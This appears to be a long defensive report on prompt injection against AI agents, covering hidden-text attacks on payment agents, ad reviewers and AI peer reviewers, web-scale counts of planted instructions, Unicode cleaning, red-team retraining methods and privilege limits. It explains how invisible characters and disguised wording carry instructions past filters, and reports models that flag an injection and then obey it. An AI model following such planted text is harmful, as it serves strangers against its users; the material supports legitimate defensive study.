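That result is hard to interpret because Zscaler doesn't report testing the same page without the hidden text. The fake site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so an agent might have paid because the visible page fooled it, as it could also fool a person, rather than because of the hidden text. Zscaler also doesn't say how many times it ran each model.

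In the second test, none of the 26 models accepted the fake DeBank site when the agent also received the real one. Only GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent received other web pages but not the real site, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the agent received nothing but the fake page. Zscaler counts these as two failures among 26 models, but they occurred under different conditions.

Almost no losses have been confirmed. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the fake documentation site had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page asked for, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. No evidence links them to an AI agent. Zscaler nevertheless writes that its sandbox tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact".

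Later accounts blurred the distinction further. The headline of Paganini (2026), *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, suggests that agents had been paying criminals. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, even reports financial losses. The incident was a sandbox experiment, but anyone using that monitor to count harms would count it as a theft.

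Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported another sighting in December 2025. A page for a deceptive advertisement contained several hidden instructions aimed at the AI system that reviews advertisements before they run. To Unit 42's knowledge, nobody had reported such a page before. The phrase "designed to bypass" the review describes the scammer's intent and is not evidence that a reviewer approved the advertisement.

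### Counting planted instructions across the web

A sighting of planted instructions on the web shows that somebody is attempting prompt injection. To learn how common such attempts are, researchers have to search pages chosen without regard to whether they look suspicious.

The largest published count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 copy of the public web for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites). Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages, but the researchers had queried those services for the phrases directly,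 so the additional results can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

Most of the text was not there to rob anyone:

| Apparent aim | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
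| Obtain a system prompt or other secrets | 13 |

Some instructions had more than one aim. In the main web copy, about 81% of the instructions came from the site's own operator, who often seems to have wanted to annoy automated visitors or keep them out. The researchers found copies of some affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection.

Across all the tests on page formats, the models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models did so in 4.2% of runs, and closed commercial models in 0.6%. In six runs a model pointed out the injection and then followed it, so a warning in Maria's summary would not guarantee that the rest was sound. The models had no tools, and hardly any of the planted instructions were dangerous.

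One page in 124,000 is a lower bound, because the search could miss instructions in other languages, unfamiliar wording or disguised text, and would have missed a site that shows its injection only to AI agents. The choice of search phrases also affects the study's finding that 99% of the injections openly tried to replace the model's task, because many of the phrases were commands of that sort, and a polite request for invoices would probably not have matched any of them.

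An agent's exposure also depends on what it searches for. The Zscaler sites were built to appear in particular searches, so a programmer's agent could come across one even if such pages were extremely rare overall.

Google reported a similar search in April 2026, which used monthly copies of the web with 2 to 3 billion pages each. A pattern search picked out candidates, Gemini classified them, and people reviewed the results. Google found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away, along with a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Several of the malicious attempts looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published.

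Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, and only the second would be good evidence of a trend. Neither search covered most social media, where text from strangers is common.

There are some hints of criminal organisation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of "organized tooling", but that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Shared templates are weak evidence on their own, because people also copy text from one another for harmless reasons. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 54 templates account for 95% of all the instructions, including the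 defensive ones, and the most common template is just a request for random numbers. Zscaler's ten linked repositories are better evidence of one operator working at some scale, though not of a market in ready-made tools.

### Hidden requests to reviewers

Academic papers are a narrower place to look for planted instructions. Some reviewers now use language models to help judge manuscripts, so an author who wants a favorable review can hide a request for praise in the file.

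*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counted 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, in July 2025, one more than first reported. The hidden text ranged from a short demand for a positive review to a detailed scheme for evaluating the paper. Those 18 are a tiny share of the archive's more than two million papers, but the count came from searches for particular phrases and would have missed other wording. Authors could also hide a request in the copy they send to a journal and remove it before posting the paper publicly, and nobody outside the journals could count those cases.

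Some defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The study rejects this explanation because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. A trap needs only a harmless marker, such as the fixed phrase in the classroom test, and doesn't need to request a good review.

It is also doubtful that the requests worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the discovered texts on a language model. The model did not follow the request to leave out negative points, and gave the paper a very high rating with or without the hidden text. This was a single simple test, however, and the controlled studies described earlier found that embedded requests could raise ratings.

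*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a review from September 2026, still reports 18 affected manuscripts, more than a year after the search. It also describes experiments in which rewording a paper's abstract without changing its meaning raised the scores AI reviewers gave. A search for hidden instructions would miss such a paper because it contains none.

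## Removing hidden characters before the model reads them

HackerOne fixed Hai by deleting tag characters from each report before the assistant read it. More generally, this defence cleans all outside text before it reaches a filter or a model. A short program can do this the same way every time, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the cleaning steps must run in the right order, and careless cleaning damages ordinary writing because some languages need the same characters that attackers use.

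### Decode, normalise, remove, check again

When the stranger's email arrives, Maria's assistant first has to decode it, turning the stored bytes into Unicode characters. It should do this only once. Web pages and web addresses can write a character as a code, and if another program decodes the text again later, characters may appear that no check has covered. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, advises developers not to convert a string after it has passed its checks. If some bytes don't form a valid character, the Unicode Consortium describes a safe practice of putting a replacement character in place of each invalid sequence and keeping the valid text beside it.

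The next step is normalisation, which gives equivalent spellings of a text one standard form. Unicode can store "é" as a single code point or as "e" followed by an accent, and the usual method, NFC, turns the second spelling into the first. A stronger method, NFKC, also replaces many stylistic variants with plain characters, such as the wide Latin letters used in Chinese and Japanese text, which undoes one kind of disguise. But the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because it can erase distinctions that carry meaning. If a supplier offers Maria 2¼ tonnes of paper, NFKC changes the quantity to 21/4.

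Neither method removes zero-width characters, tag characters or variation selectors. The Unicode Consortium made variation sequences stable under normalisation so that text could keep a chosen form of a Chinese character. Normalisation also doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a". A developer who only normalises the text therefore leaves most of the hidden channels open.

The application has to remove or flag invisible characters that have no legitimate use in the field it is reading. An account number doesn't need them, but the body of an email might.

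After removing hidden characters, an application should check the text again, because removal can create new problems. AWS gives an example from Java, a programming language that stores some characters, including tag characters, as two halves. If a program deletes a tag character with stray halves on either side, those halves can join to form a new tag character. AWS recommends deleting stray halves as well and repeating the process until a pass changes nothing. Deleting a character can also bring a letter next to an accent, so the text is no longer normalised. The same can happen when an application joins two normalised pieces of text, as it does whenever it builds a prompt.

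### One cleaned copy for the filter and the model

If the application cleans the email for the filter but passes the original to the model, the filter approves an ordinary enquiry about prices, while the model receives that enquiry plus a hidden sentence about invoices.

Removing hidden characters only after the filter has checked the text can help an attacker. Zero-width characters may split words the filter would have recognised, letting the attack through. Removing them then restores those words before the model reads the text.

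To avoid both, the application should make one cleaned copy and give it to both the filter and the model. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses between the stages of language-model systems, also recommends comparing the original with the cleaned copy and raising an alert if cleaning removed any control or format characters. It also recommends testing whether the filter's tokeniser and the model's treat unusual characters the same way, since they can turn identical text into different tokens.

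Cleaning only the chat box would miss text that reaches the model by other routes, such as a stranger's email, web pages, attachments and saved notes. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, provides one cleaning function for incoming messages, retrieved documents and tool output, which are the right inputs to cover. The function's five steps delete the main zero-width characters, including both joiners, but not tag characters. The last step also inserts a zero-width character to stop outside text from closing a quoted block early. Another program that cleaned the text afterwards would delete that character and undo the protection.

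A program that builds a searchable collection should remove hidden characters before it splits files into chunks and computes their embeddings. It's worth cleaning each passage again when the retriever returns it, because some files in the collection may predate the cleaner.

An agent that runs code can bypass this cleaning if it can open the original file. It can decode a hidden message with a short program, as models did in Graves's trivia test, and print it in ordinary letters, which no character cleaner would remove. Giving the code tool only the cleaned copy prevents this.

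### What deletion breaks

| Characters | Legitimate use | Effect of deleting them |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | Spelling in Persian, Malayalam, Sinhala and other languages | Wrong letter shapes, sometimes a different word |
| Zero-width joiner between emoji | Compound emoji, such as families | One picture becomes several |
| Zero width space | Word and line breaks in Thai, Khmer and Burmese | Lost break points |
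| Tag characters | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | A black flag |
| Variation selectors | Colour or plain emoji, variants of Chinese and Mongolian characters | Possibly the wrong version |

AWS accepts the loss of a few flag emoji because it does not affect most business-critical work. That seems fair for tag characters, but losing the joiners is more serious. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, the same letters mean "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. Removing the joiner from "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala produces a form that the Consortium calls unacceptable.

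To keep the useful joiners, a cleaner could follow the Consortium's security rules, which allow a joiner only where it normally changes how the neighbouring letters look. It could keep a non-joiner between two Persian letters, for example, and delete one in the middle of an English word. But the Consortium wrote these rules for identifiers, such as account names and web addresses, and says that excluding a character from identifiers does not affect its use in general text. An application that applies the rules to whole emails should expect some legitimate uses that the rules exclude.

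Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) propose a more general rule in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, a March proposal to the Consortium. They define an invisible character as "misplaced" when software cannot reasonably interpret it in its context. Examples are a tag character outside a valid emoji sequence, a variation selector with no suitable character before it, and two identical joiners in a row. The proposal lists prompt injection among the abuses it is meant to address. It would also reverse the older advice that software should show nothing when it cannot use such a character. Software would instead display a misplaced character as a missing glyph, typically an empty box, so that the reader knows something is there.

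The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists new definitions and requirements for variation selectors, so the Consortium seems to have taken up at least part of the proposal. A stricter cleaner can keep a variation selector only in combinations on the Consortium's approved lists, if its developers keep its copy of the lists up to date.

Lookalike letters are harder to clean because each is a normal letter in its own alphabet. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compared two replacement tables for programs that detect AI-written text. A short table of 47 pairs removed 61.8% of the substituted characters, and the Unicode Consortium's full list removed 98.0%. But the full list did not restore the detectors' performance, and it caused four of the nine detectors to flag more unaltered human writing as AI-written, which the short table did not do for any detector.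 The Consortium designed its list for comparing two strings, so it merges some ordinary characters, such as a capital "I" and a small "l". This helps spot fake account names but misspells normal English, which probably explains part of the harm.

### Removing, flagging or rejecting

In an ordinary chat box, removing invisible characters is usually the best choice. Users often paste text from websites without knowing that it contains them, and an error message would be confusing. Denied topics, a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, can detect or block tag characters but cannot remove them and pass on the rest of the text. AWS advises developers to test the feature for false positives on the traffic they expect, and to use a program that removes the characters if the feature is unsuitable.

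In a code repository, however, silently deleting a character can change what a program does and destroys evidence of an attack. The Unicode Consortium describes a "Show Hidden" mode that displays such characters on request, which would suit code reviewers. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends forbidding invisible characters in high-risk contexts unless the author writes them as visible codes. Under that rule, the repository would reject a change with a raw invisible character in a command, but a programmer who needed one in a Persian message could still include it by writing its code.

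For a multilingual document store, I would keep every original unchanged and give the model a copy cleaned by the context rules above. Rejecting whole files would exclude legitimate documents, and deleting all joiners would corrupt them. Someone who reads the language should review any cases that remain doubtful. *ResumeShield* (2026), a system for screening job applications, leaves a marker wherever it removes text that looks like an instruction, so an auditor can see that something is missing. A similar marker could replace suspicious runs of invisible characters.

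### How much cleaning helps

No published study seems to measure how often injections succeed against a whole assistant before and after character cleaning alone. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of instructions planted in web content, reports that cleaning HTML and Unicode made models follow such instructions less often, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of cleaning. It also cautions that cleaning may lower recall. The case for character cleaning therefore rests mainly on engineering reasoning and single retests such as HackerOne's.

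The closest measurements come from Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, who attacked Laya, a small open model that reads a text and picks one of several named options. They applied 12 Unicode tricks to 566 synthetic texts. In the version of Laya that they had trained further, the tricks cost the model an average of 34.9% of the answers it had previously got right. They then tried two cleaners:

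| Cleaner | Right answers lost to the 12 tricks |
|---|---|
| None | 34.9% |
| Narrow: removes zero-width spaces and replaces Cyrillic lookalikes | 23.7% |
| Broad: applies NFKC, removes all format characters and variation selectors, replaces Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes | 1.5% |

A cleaner that removes only a short list of known characters evidently misses many others, and removing whole categories of characters works much better. But Khan and P knew which attacks they would use when they wrote the broad cleaner, so 1.5% is probably too favourable for unanticipated attacks.

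Neither cleaner lowered this version's accuracy on unaltered text. This is only weak evidence that the cleaners do no damage, because a model can often choose the right label for a misspelled sentence. Most of the tricks also contained no instruction, so the drop in correct answers shows that they made the model misclassify text, not that it followed an attacker's instructions.

Shill and Nandi found that cleaning restored 97% of documents with added zero-width characters to their exact original form. Most of the others differed only in characters that NFKC changes anyway. For human authors whose text contained the added characters, cleaning reduced one detector's false positive rate from 98.5% to 1.0%.

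Cleaning restored none of the documents in which synonyms had replaced about a fifth of the words. Khan and P similarly found that injections disguising only their command words, for example with digits in place of letters, succeeded 15.5% of the time with or without the broad cleaner, even though the cleaner also deleted sentences that looked like attacks.

Removing invisible characters stops an attacker from using them to hide instructions, but the attacker can still write the instructions in plain words, paraphrase them, or put them in white text on a white page. AWS therefore recommends keeping other defences against prompt injection in place.

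### A regression test for characters

A regression test is a fixed set of checks that developers repeat after every change. For a cleaner, it needs disguised attacks, the plain version of each, and legitimate text in many languages. Let $C(x)$ be the cleaned version of a text $x$. The cleaner should satisfy three conditions:

- $C(d) = C(p)$, where $d$ is a disguised text and $p$ is its plain version. If the disguise is a wholly invisible sentence, $p$ is the same email without that sentence.
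- $C(t) = t$ for every legitimate text $t$ that is already normalised.
- $C(C(x)) = C(x)$ for every text, so that a second pass changes nothing.

The one-pass Java program that AWS criticises fails the last condition. AWS's improved sample meets it but would also delete about 2,000 rare Chinese characters, because it looks for stray halves by checking only the last 16 bits of each code point, and those characters happen to match. A test set with a wide range of Chinese text would reveal the mistake.

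Which languages a test set includes matters more than how many. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on payment agents, checked its input scanner for false positives on 50 harmless texts, including emoji-heavy reviews and prose in Spanish, French, German and Hebrew. This is a sensible model for a small test set, but none of those four languages normally needs a joiner, so the set could not show whether a cleaner damages Persian or Sinhala. The test for Maria's assistant should include Persian, Sinhala, Malayalam, Thai, compound emoji, the Scottish flag and a price list with fractions.

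The scanner in the same study caught lookalike letters, zero-width characters and wide Latin letters, but missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding, two common ways of rewriting text as codes. The study reports results by type of disguise, which is more useful than a single pass rate that could hide a complete failure on one type.

Because a cleaner gives the same output every time, each of these checks needs only one run. The team should then send the texts through every route into the application, such as email, attachments and search results, and check the logs to confirm that the filter and the model received identical text. The team can also run a few live trials to compare how often the model follows the disguised and plain versions. If cleaning works, a disguised instruction should succeed no more often than a plain one.

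The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the filter or the software that handles text. New versions of Unicode are another reason to repeat it, since version 18.0 added 13,047 characters.

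## Retraining on red-team findings and limiting what an agent can do

Cleaning the characters in an email doesn't help when a stranger asks for the invoices in plain words. If a red team shows that such a request works, the company has to change the filter, the model, or what the assistant is allowed to do.

### From a report to a catalogue entry

Suppose the red team reports that one email made Maria's assistant forward her invoices in 4 of 20 attempts. The developers first reproduce the result on the current version and use the logs to find out which stage failed. They then decide whether the problem is new or a reworded version of one they already know.

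Gavish describes how Google does this for Workspace, its suite of office applications, where Gemini can read a user's mail and documents. Findings come from human red teams, automated attack programs, outside researchers who report flaws for a reward, and published attacks. Google also invites researchers to live events where they attack features before release. Its security staff reproduce each finding, check it for duplicates, label it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

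Checking red-team findings for duplicates affects how a team fixes them. Twenty emails that all claim Maria has already approved a transfer are one finding, and a team that counts them as twenty may write twenty narrow fixes.

Google then uses a tool called Simula to generate variants of each catalogued attack, and uses these variants to train and test its defences.

### Which layer to change

Google has four kinds of defence to choose from:

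| Defence | How Google changes it | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as user confirmation, link cleaning and limits on combining tools | A configuration update | A narrow rule misses other versions of the attack |
| Trained classifiers | Retraining on the new variants | May learn the style of the variants |
| Defences that prompt a language model | Rewritten instructions | The model may not follow them |
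| Gemini itself | Further training to disregard planted instructions | Slow, and never certain |

Fixed rules are the quickest to change. Google can block a known attack text with a simple pattern while it prepares a broader repair. David C's warning about lists of banned phrases also applies to this kind of pattern, so the pattern is best treated as a stopgap. A rule about actions lasts longer. If the assistant can't send attachments to unknown addresses, rewording the request won't help the stranger.

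The company behind Maria's assistant probably rents its model from another company and can't retrain it. It can report the attack to the model's developer, but it has to make its own fix in the software around the model.

### Before and after the repair

Google tests a defence by running simulated attacks against Gmail, Docs and other applications with the defence switched on and then off. Since nothing else changes, any difference in the attacks' success rate should come from the defence. Gavish reports that training has made Gemini much better at ignoring planted instructions without making it less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures for either claim.

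A before-and-after comparison needs enough attempts to distinguish a real improvement from chance. If the invoice email worked 4 times in 20 before the repair and never in 20 afterwards, the repair may still have done nothing, because four successes spread at random over the 40 attempts would all fall in the first 20 about 5% of the time. A few hundred attempts would settle the question and are easy to run.

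The test also needs attacks that the defence was not trained on. Google divides its synthetic attacks into training and validation sets, but the split may not be strict, because two variants of one original attack could end up in different sets. Gavish doesn't say whether Google keeps them together, as Shire and Kim did. Shire and Kim's retrained filters stopped blocking harmless prompts in the style of the added examples but still blocked many others. A test that used only the familiar style would have missed those remaining errors.

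A repaired assistant also has to remain useful. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure three rates: how often the attack succeeds, and how often the agent finishes the user's task with and without an attack. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, Meta's PromptGuard filter reduced the success rate of ready-made attacks from 33.3% to 10.3%, but it also reduced the share of user tasks completed during those attacks from 44.5% to 25.5%.

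### More attacks, weaker agent

Developers often harden an agent by collecting every automated attack that works and retraining on all of them. In November 2026, a team from the University of Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang University in China and KTH in Sweden found that a larger collection does not necessarily give a better result, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

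The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working injections collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hard tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

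The researchers suspect that the tools settled on a few techniques. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these compare wording rather than technique. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such rewordings may learn to resist a few tricks and remain vulnerable to the rest.

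The counts in the table fit this explanation. PISmith broke 385 tasks, with about 19 working injections for each, and RL-Hammer broke 187, with about 23 for each. Covering more tasks didn't make up for whatever PISmith's collection lacked.

However, the experiment is only weak evidence that more attacks make an agent weaker, though it is good evidence that they don't guarantee a stronger one. If the two sets of 40 outcomes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 19 against 11 about one time in ten. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, but four coin tosses give at least three heads 31% of the time.

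He and colleagues, from the same three universities, had found something similar in June 2026. They added RL-Hammer's attacks to the training data for Qwen3-4B. Most of these attacks followed two templates. After training, the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. But the average across five unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training helped overall.

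Gavish reports that Google's workflow increased synthetic data generation by 75%, but that figure doesn't show how many new techniques the additional data covers. Other counts of training data should be read with the same caution.

OpenAI has done this kind of training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play, with attacker and defender improving against each other, and then used to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection. Robustness improved when OpenAI scaled up the attacker's search for each attack, the computing power for self-play, and the training environments together. Scaling up the environments may have added some of the variety that more attacks on the same tasks would lack. GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several turns, so those are sensible places for a human red team to start.

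### Paying the attacker for new techniques

The November study proposes PIPETTE, a system that groups successful attacks by the trick they rely on. The attack tool gets a bonus whenever it succeeds with a trick that is new to the collection.

He and colleagues' system, RETA, which looks like PIPETTE's forerunner, shows how such a reward can work. A language model reads each generated attack and writes a short description of how it tries to make the agent act. The system compares this with a dictionary of techniques it already knows, and a judging model gives a score $s$ from 1 to 5 for how fully the known techniques explain the new attack. The reward for novelty is

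$$r = 1 - \frac{s-1}{4}.$$

An attack that the dictionary fully explains earns 0, however unusual its wording, and one it doesn't explain at all earns 1. The attacker gets a separate reward for success, so it can't gain much from strange texts that never work.

The system rebuilds the dictionary every 50 training steps and adds successful attacks that scored 1 or 2. Repeating those attacks then earns little reward for novelty, so the attacker has to try different ones.

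The direct evidence for the reward is modest. Over five phases of training without it, the attacks became easier to explain by known techniques, and an unseen attack's success rate against newly trained defenders rose from 20% to 25%. With the reward, the attacks became harder to explain, and the success rate fell from 50% to 20%. However, the run with the reward started from a much worse position, and the two runs ended only five percentage points apart.

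### Does this action serve the request?

PIPETTE also retrains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves what the user asked for. This is more reliable than judging the email by how it looks, because the stranger can keep rewriting the email but can't change Maria's request.

In RETA, the agent writes out its reasoning after reading each tool result. A judging model reads this reasoning and checks whether the agent identified any text meant to redirect it, and whether its planned tool calls follow from the user's task alone. The agent also earns larger rewards for not carrying out the injected task and for completing the user's task. An agent that refuses everything loses the reward for completing the user's task.

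The written check seems to help. Among versions of Qwen3-4B trained on example responses, adding it reduced the success rate of unseen ready-made attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. An attacker that kept revising its texts succeeded more often, but its success rate also fell, from 40.0% to 27.5%. The full RETA system, with the wider range of attacks and reward-based training, reduced that rate to 7.5%.

In PIPETTE's own results on AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against each of two small models, according to Zorz. But attackers that rewrote their injections over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks on the three models tested that way. Nasr and colleagues had found much higher success rates against many earlier defences, but with different models and attackers.

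Ten per cent of 40 is four tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 24% on tasks like these. The researchers chose the 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rate is probably higher than it would be on ordinary tasks. The 10% figure is useful for comparing defences but doesn't estimate how often Maria's assistant would fail.

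When not under attack, the hardened model completed 64.95% of tasks and the original completed 61.86%. These percentages correspond to 63 and 60 of the 97 clean tasks in He and colleagues' study. A difference of three tasks is no evidence of improvement, but it suggests that the training did little damage.

He and colleagues found two patterns in RETA's remaining failures. Sometimes the agent wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out. At other times it refused to use information the user's task required. If Maria asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, for example, the amount has to come from a document that a stranger could have written. A check that rejects everything from outside would block the payment as well as any attack.

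### Disguising harmless examples too

Retraining a filter carries a similar danger. If all the disguised examples in the training data are attacks, the filter can learn to treat disguise itself as the sign of an attack. Oblakov and colleagues tried to prevent this in HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the Russian and English filter, by applying the same eight disguises to harmful and harmless examples. The disguises included inserted symbols, Latin spelling of Russian words, and zero-width characters. Disguised examples made up 38,729 of the 464,092 training examples, about 8%.

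In one experiment, the developers removed the disguised replies from the training data but kept the disguised requests. The filter then did worse on disguised harmless text in seven of eight conditions and caught no more of the disguised harmful text. Earlier results showed that training on both disguised requests and replies still left a tradeoff between misses and false alarms.

One finding from their tests led to a very specific repair. An early version missed 67.5% of harmful requests that looked as if someone had typed Russian with the keyboard set to English. The developers found that their training and test programs converted a few letters differently. They made the two programs agree and rebalanced the disguised examples, and the released version missed 12.5%. The versions also differed in other ways, so the correction may not explain the whole drop. Because training now used the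 test's conversion rule, the miss rate is probably higher for text that follows another rule.

The filter's training data overlaps with its Russian prompt injection test because the developers used the same public collection as a source for both. They also made disguised training examples from some of the attacks in that collection. Removing the overlapping attacks, at least 27.1% of the test, changes the filter's recall by less than 0.1 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the overlap didn't affect the result, since the filter missed only four attacks before the removal and nobody knows how it would have done on the others without that training.

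The true overlap may be larger, because the developers' search compared sequences of words within one language and couldn't detect translated or disguised copies. It found only 0.07% overlap for the English version of the test, which consists of translations of the same attacks.

Oblakov and colleagues also set aside 156 Russian conversations before development began and tested the finished filter on them once. The filter caught all 22 prompt injections, though with so few examples the true miss rate could be as high as about 13%. But it also blocked 40 of 71 harmless replies (56%), compared with 4.3% on the Russian test set the developers had consulted during development. Many of the harmless replies continued a role-play that someone had started as a jailbreak, which may explain the false alarms. The developers could easily have missed this weakness without the set they held back. None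 of their tests used an attacker who adapted to the filter.

### Release and monitoring

A fix that passes these tests can still fail on real mail, so a cautious company would release it to a few users first. According to CyberMaterial's *NCSC releases agentic AI security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends starting agents in small pilots with clearly defined tasks. It also advises organisations to decide beforehand who monitors an agent, who reviews incidents and who can shut it down.

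David C advises logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes as well as its use of tools. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. If Maria's assistant tries three times in one morning to send a file to an unknown address, and a rule blocks it each time, someone should read that morning's mail even though no invoice has left the firm. The email responsible then goes into the catalogue as a new finding.

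### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

In the invented example of the four-link chain, the stranger had a 1.2% chance of success per email. If retraining reduces the share of planted instructions that the model obeys from 10% to 1%, that chance falls to 0.12%. But a stranger who sends 100 emails, each with an independent chance, still has about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. A rule that stops the assistant from sending files to unknown addresses reduces the last link's probability to zero for that outcome, however many emails the stranger sends.

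This is the reasoning behind defence by design. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so developers should assume the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For Maria's assistant, that means reading all her mail and sending anything in it to anyone.

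Least privilege reduces this worst case by giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that writes a morning summary needs permission to read new messages, but not to open last year's invoices or send mail. CyberMaterial reports that the National Cyber Security Centre also recommends granting access for the shortest possible time, with temporary credentials that the organisation can revoke when the task is finished.

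David C cites a stricter rule from an online discussion, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. While the assistant reads the stranger's email, it can do only what the stranger is allowed to do, which does not include opening Maria's invoices.

The Record reports, apparently about this rule, that its author accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". An email assistant under this rule would have hardly any tools for most of the day, because an inbox is full of messages from outsiders.

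### Planning before reading

Developers can recover some of that usefulness by separating the decision about what to do from the reading of untrusted text. He and colleagues mention two designs of this kind, CaMeL and IPIGuard, which plan the work before the agent sees any outside content.

In a simple version, Maria asks the assistant to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice. One model receives only her request and writes a plan to find the supplier's newest invoice, read the amount, and prepare a payment to the account already on file. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. An ordinary program checks that the answer is a number before continuing. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a payment or change the recipient, because the model that reads the invoice doesn't decide which payments to make or who receives them.

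Separation protects the order of the steps and the choice of tools, but it doesn't verify a document's contents. A poisoned invoice can still contain a false amount, and if the account number also came from the invoice, the stranger could still redirect the money.

Some requests don't fit this design. If Maria asks the assistant to do whatever her accountant's latest email says, the plan depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. A strict system would have to refuse or ask her what to do.

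This loss is hard to measure. He and colleagues left such designs out of their comparison because they think current benchmarks can't test them fairly. In some benchmark tasks, a plan made in advance makes the attack meaningless. In others, it blocks information that the agent needs to finish the task.

### Asking the user

Asking the user to confirm each action is more flexible, because the assistant can propose anything and Maria decides. This works only if she sees what will actually happen. The confirmation window should take the recipient and the list of attachments from the tool call rather than from the model's description of the action, which the stranger's email may also have influenced.

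Approval requests also take up Maria's attention. If the assistant asks for approval 30 times a day, she will answer about 7,500 requests in a working year, and perhaps one of them will be hostile. She would soon stop reading them. A company can reduce the number by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that send information outside the firm, and by allowing replies to known contacts without approval. Each exception gives an attacker some opportunity, since a stranger may control a known contact's account.

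These limits also cover only the routes that someone thought of. GitHub had to stop its assistant from displaying images because data could leak through them, and no rule about sending messages would have prevented that. Designing the limits therefore includes making a list of everything the agent can reach, similar to the red team's map of inputs and outputs.

### Whether injection can be eliminated

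David C writes in an article for the National Cyber Security Centre that there is a good chance developers will never properly mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection. In David C's view, detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions, and marking outside text as data are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a model that has none. David C still recommends some of these methods because they make attacks harder, but advises buyers to be wary of any product claimed to "stop" prompt injection.

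This is a judgement about likelihood, not a proof. It also dates from December 2025, and newer models follow planted instructions much less often, though some attacks can still succeed. The agencies' view had changed little by May 2026, when cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives prompt injection as an example of a weakness that agents inherit from the language models at their core.

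Defence by design aims to block certain actions even if the model fails to recognise a planted instruction and obeys it. Developers can test these limits as they would test any other software, without estimating how persuasive an email might be. People still disagree about how much useful work an agent can do within such limits. It can easily summarise mail, but an agent that handles a whole inbox on its own is harder to restrict because it has to respond to strangers' messages, so their words must influence its actions.

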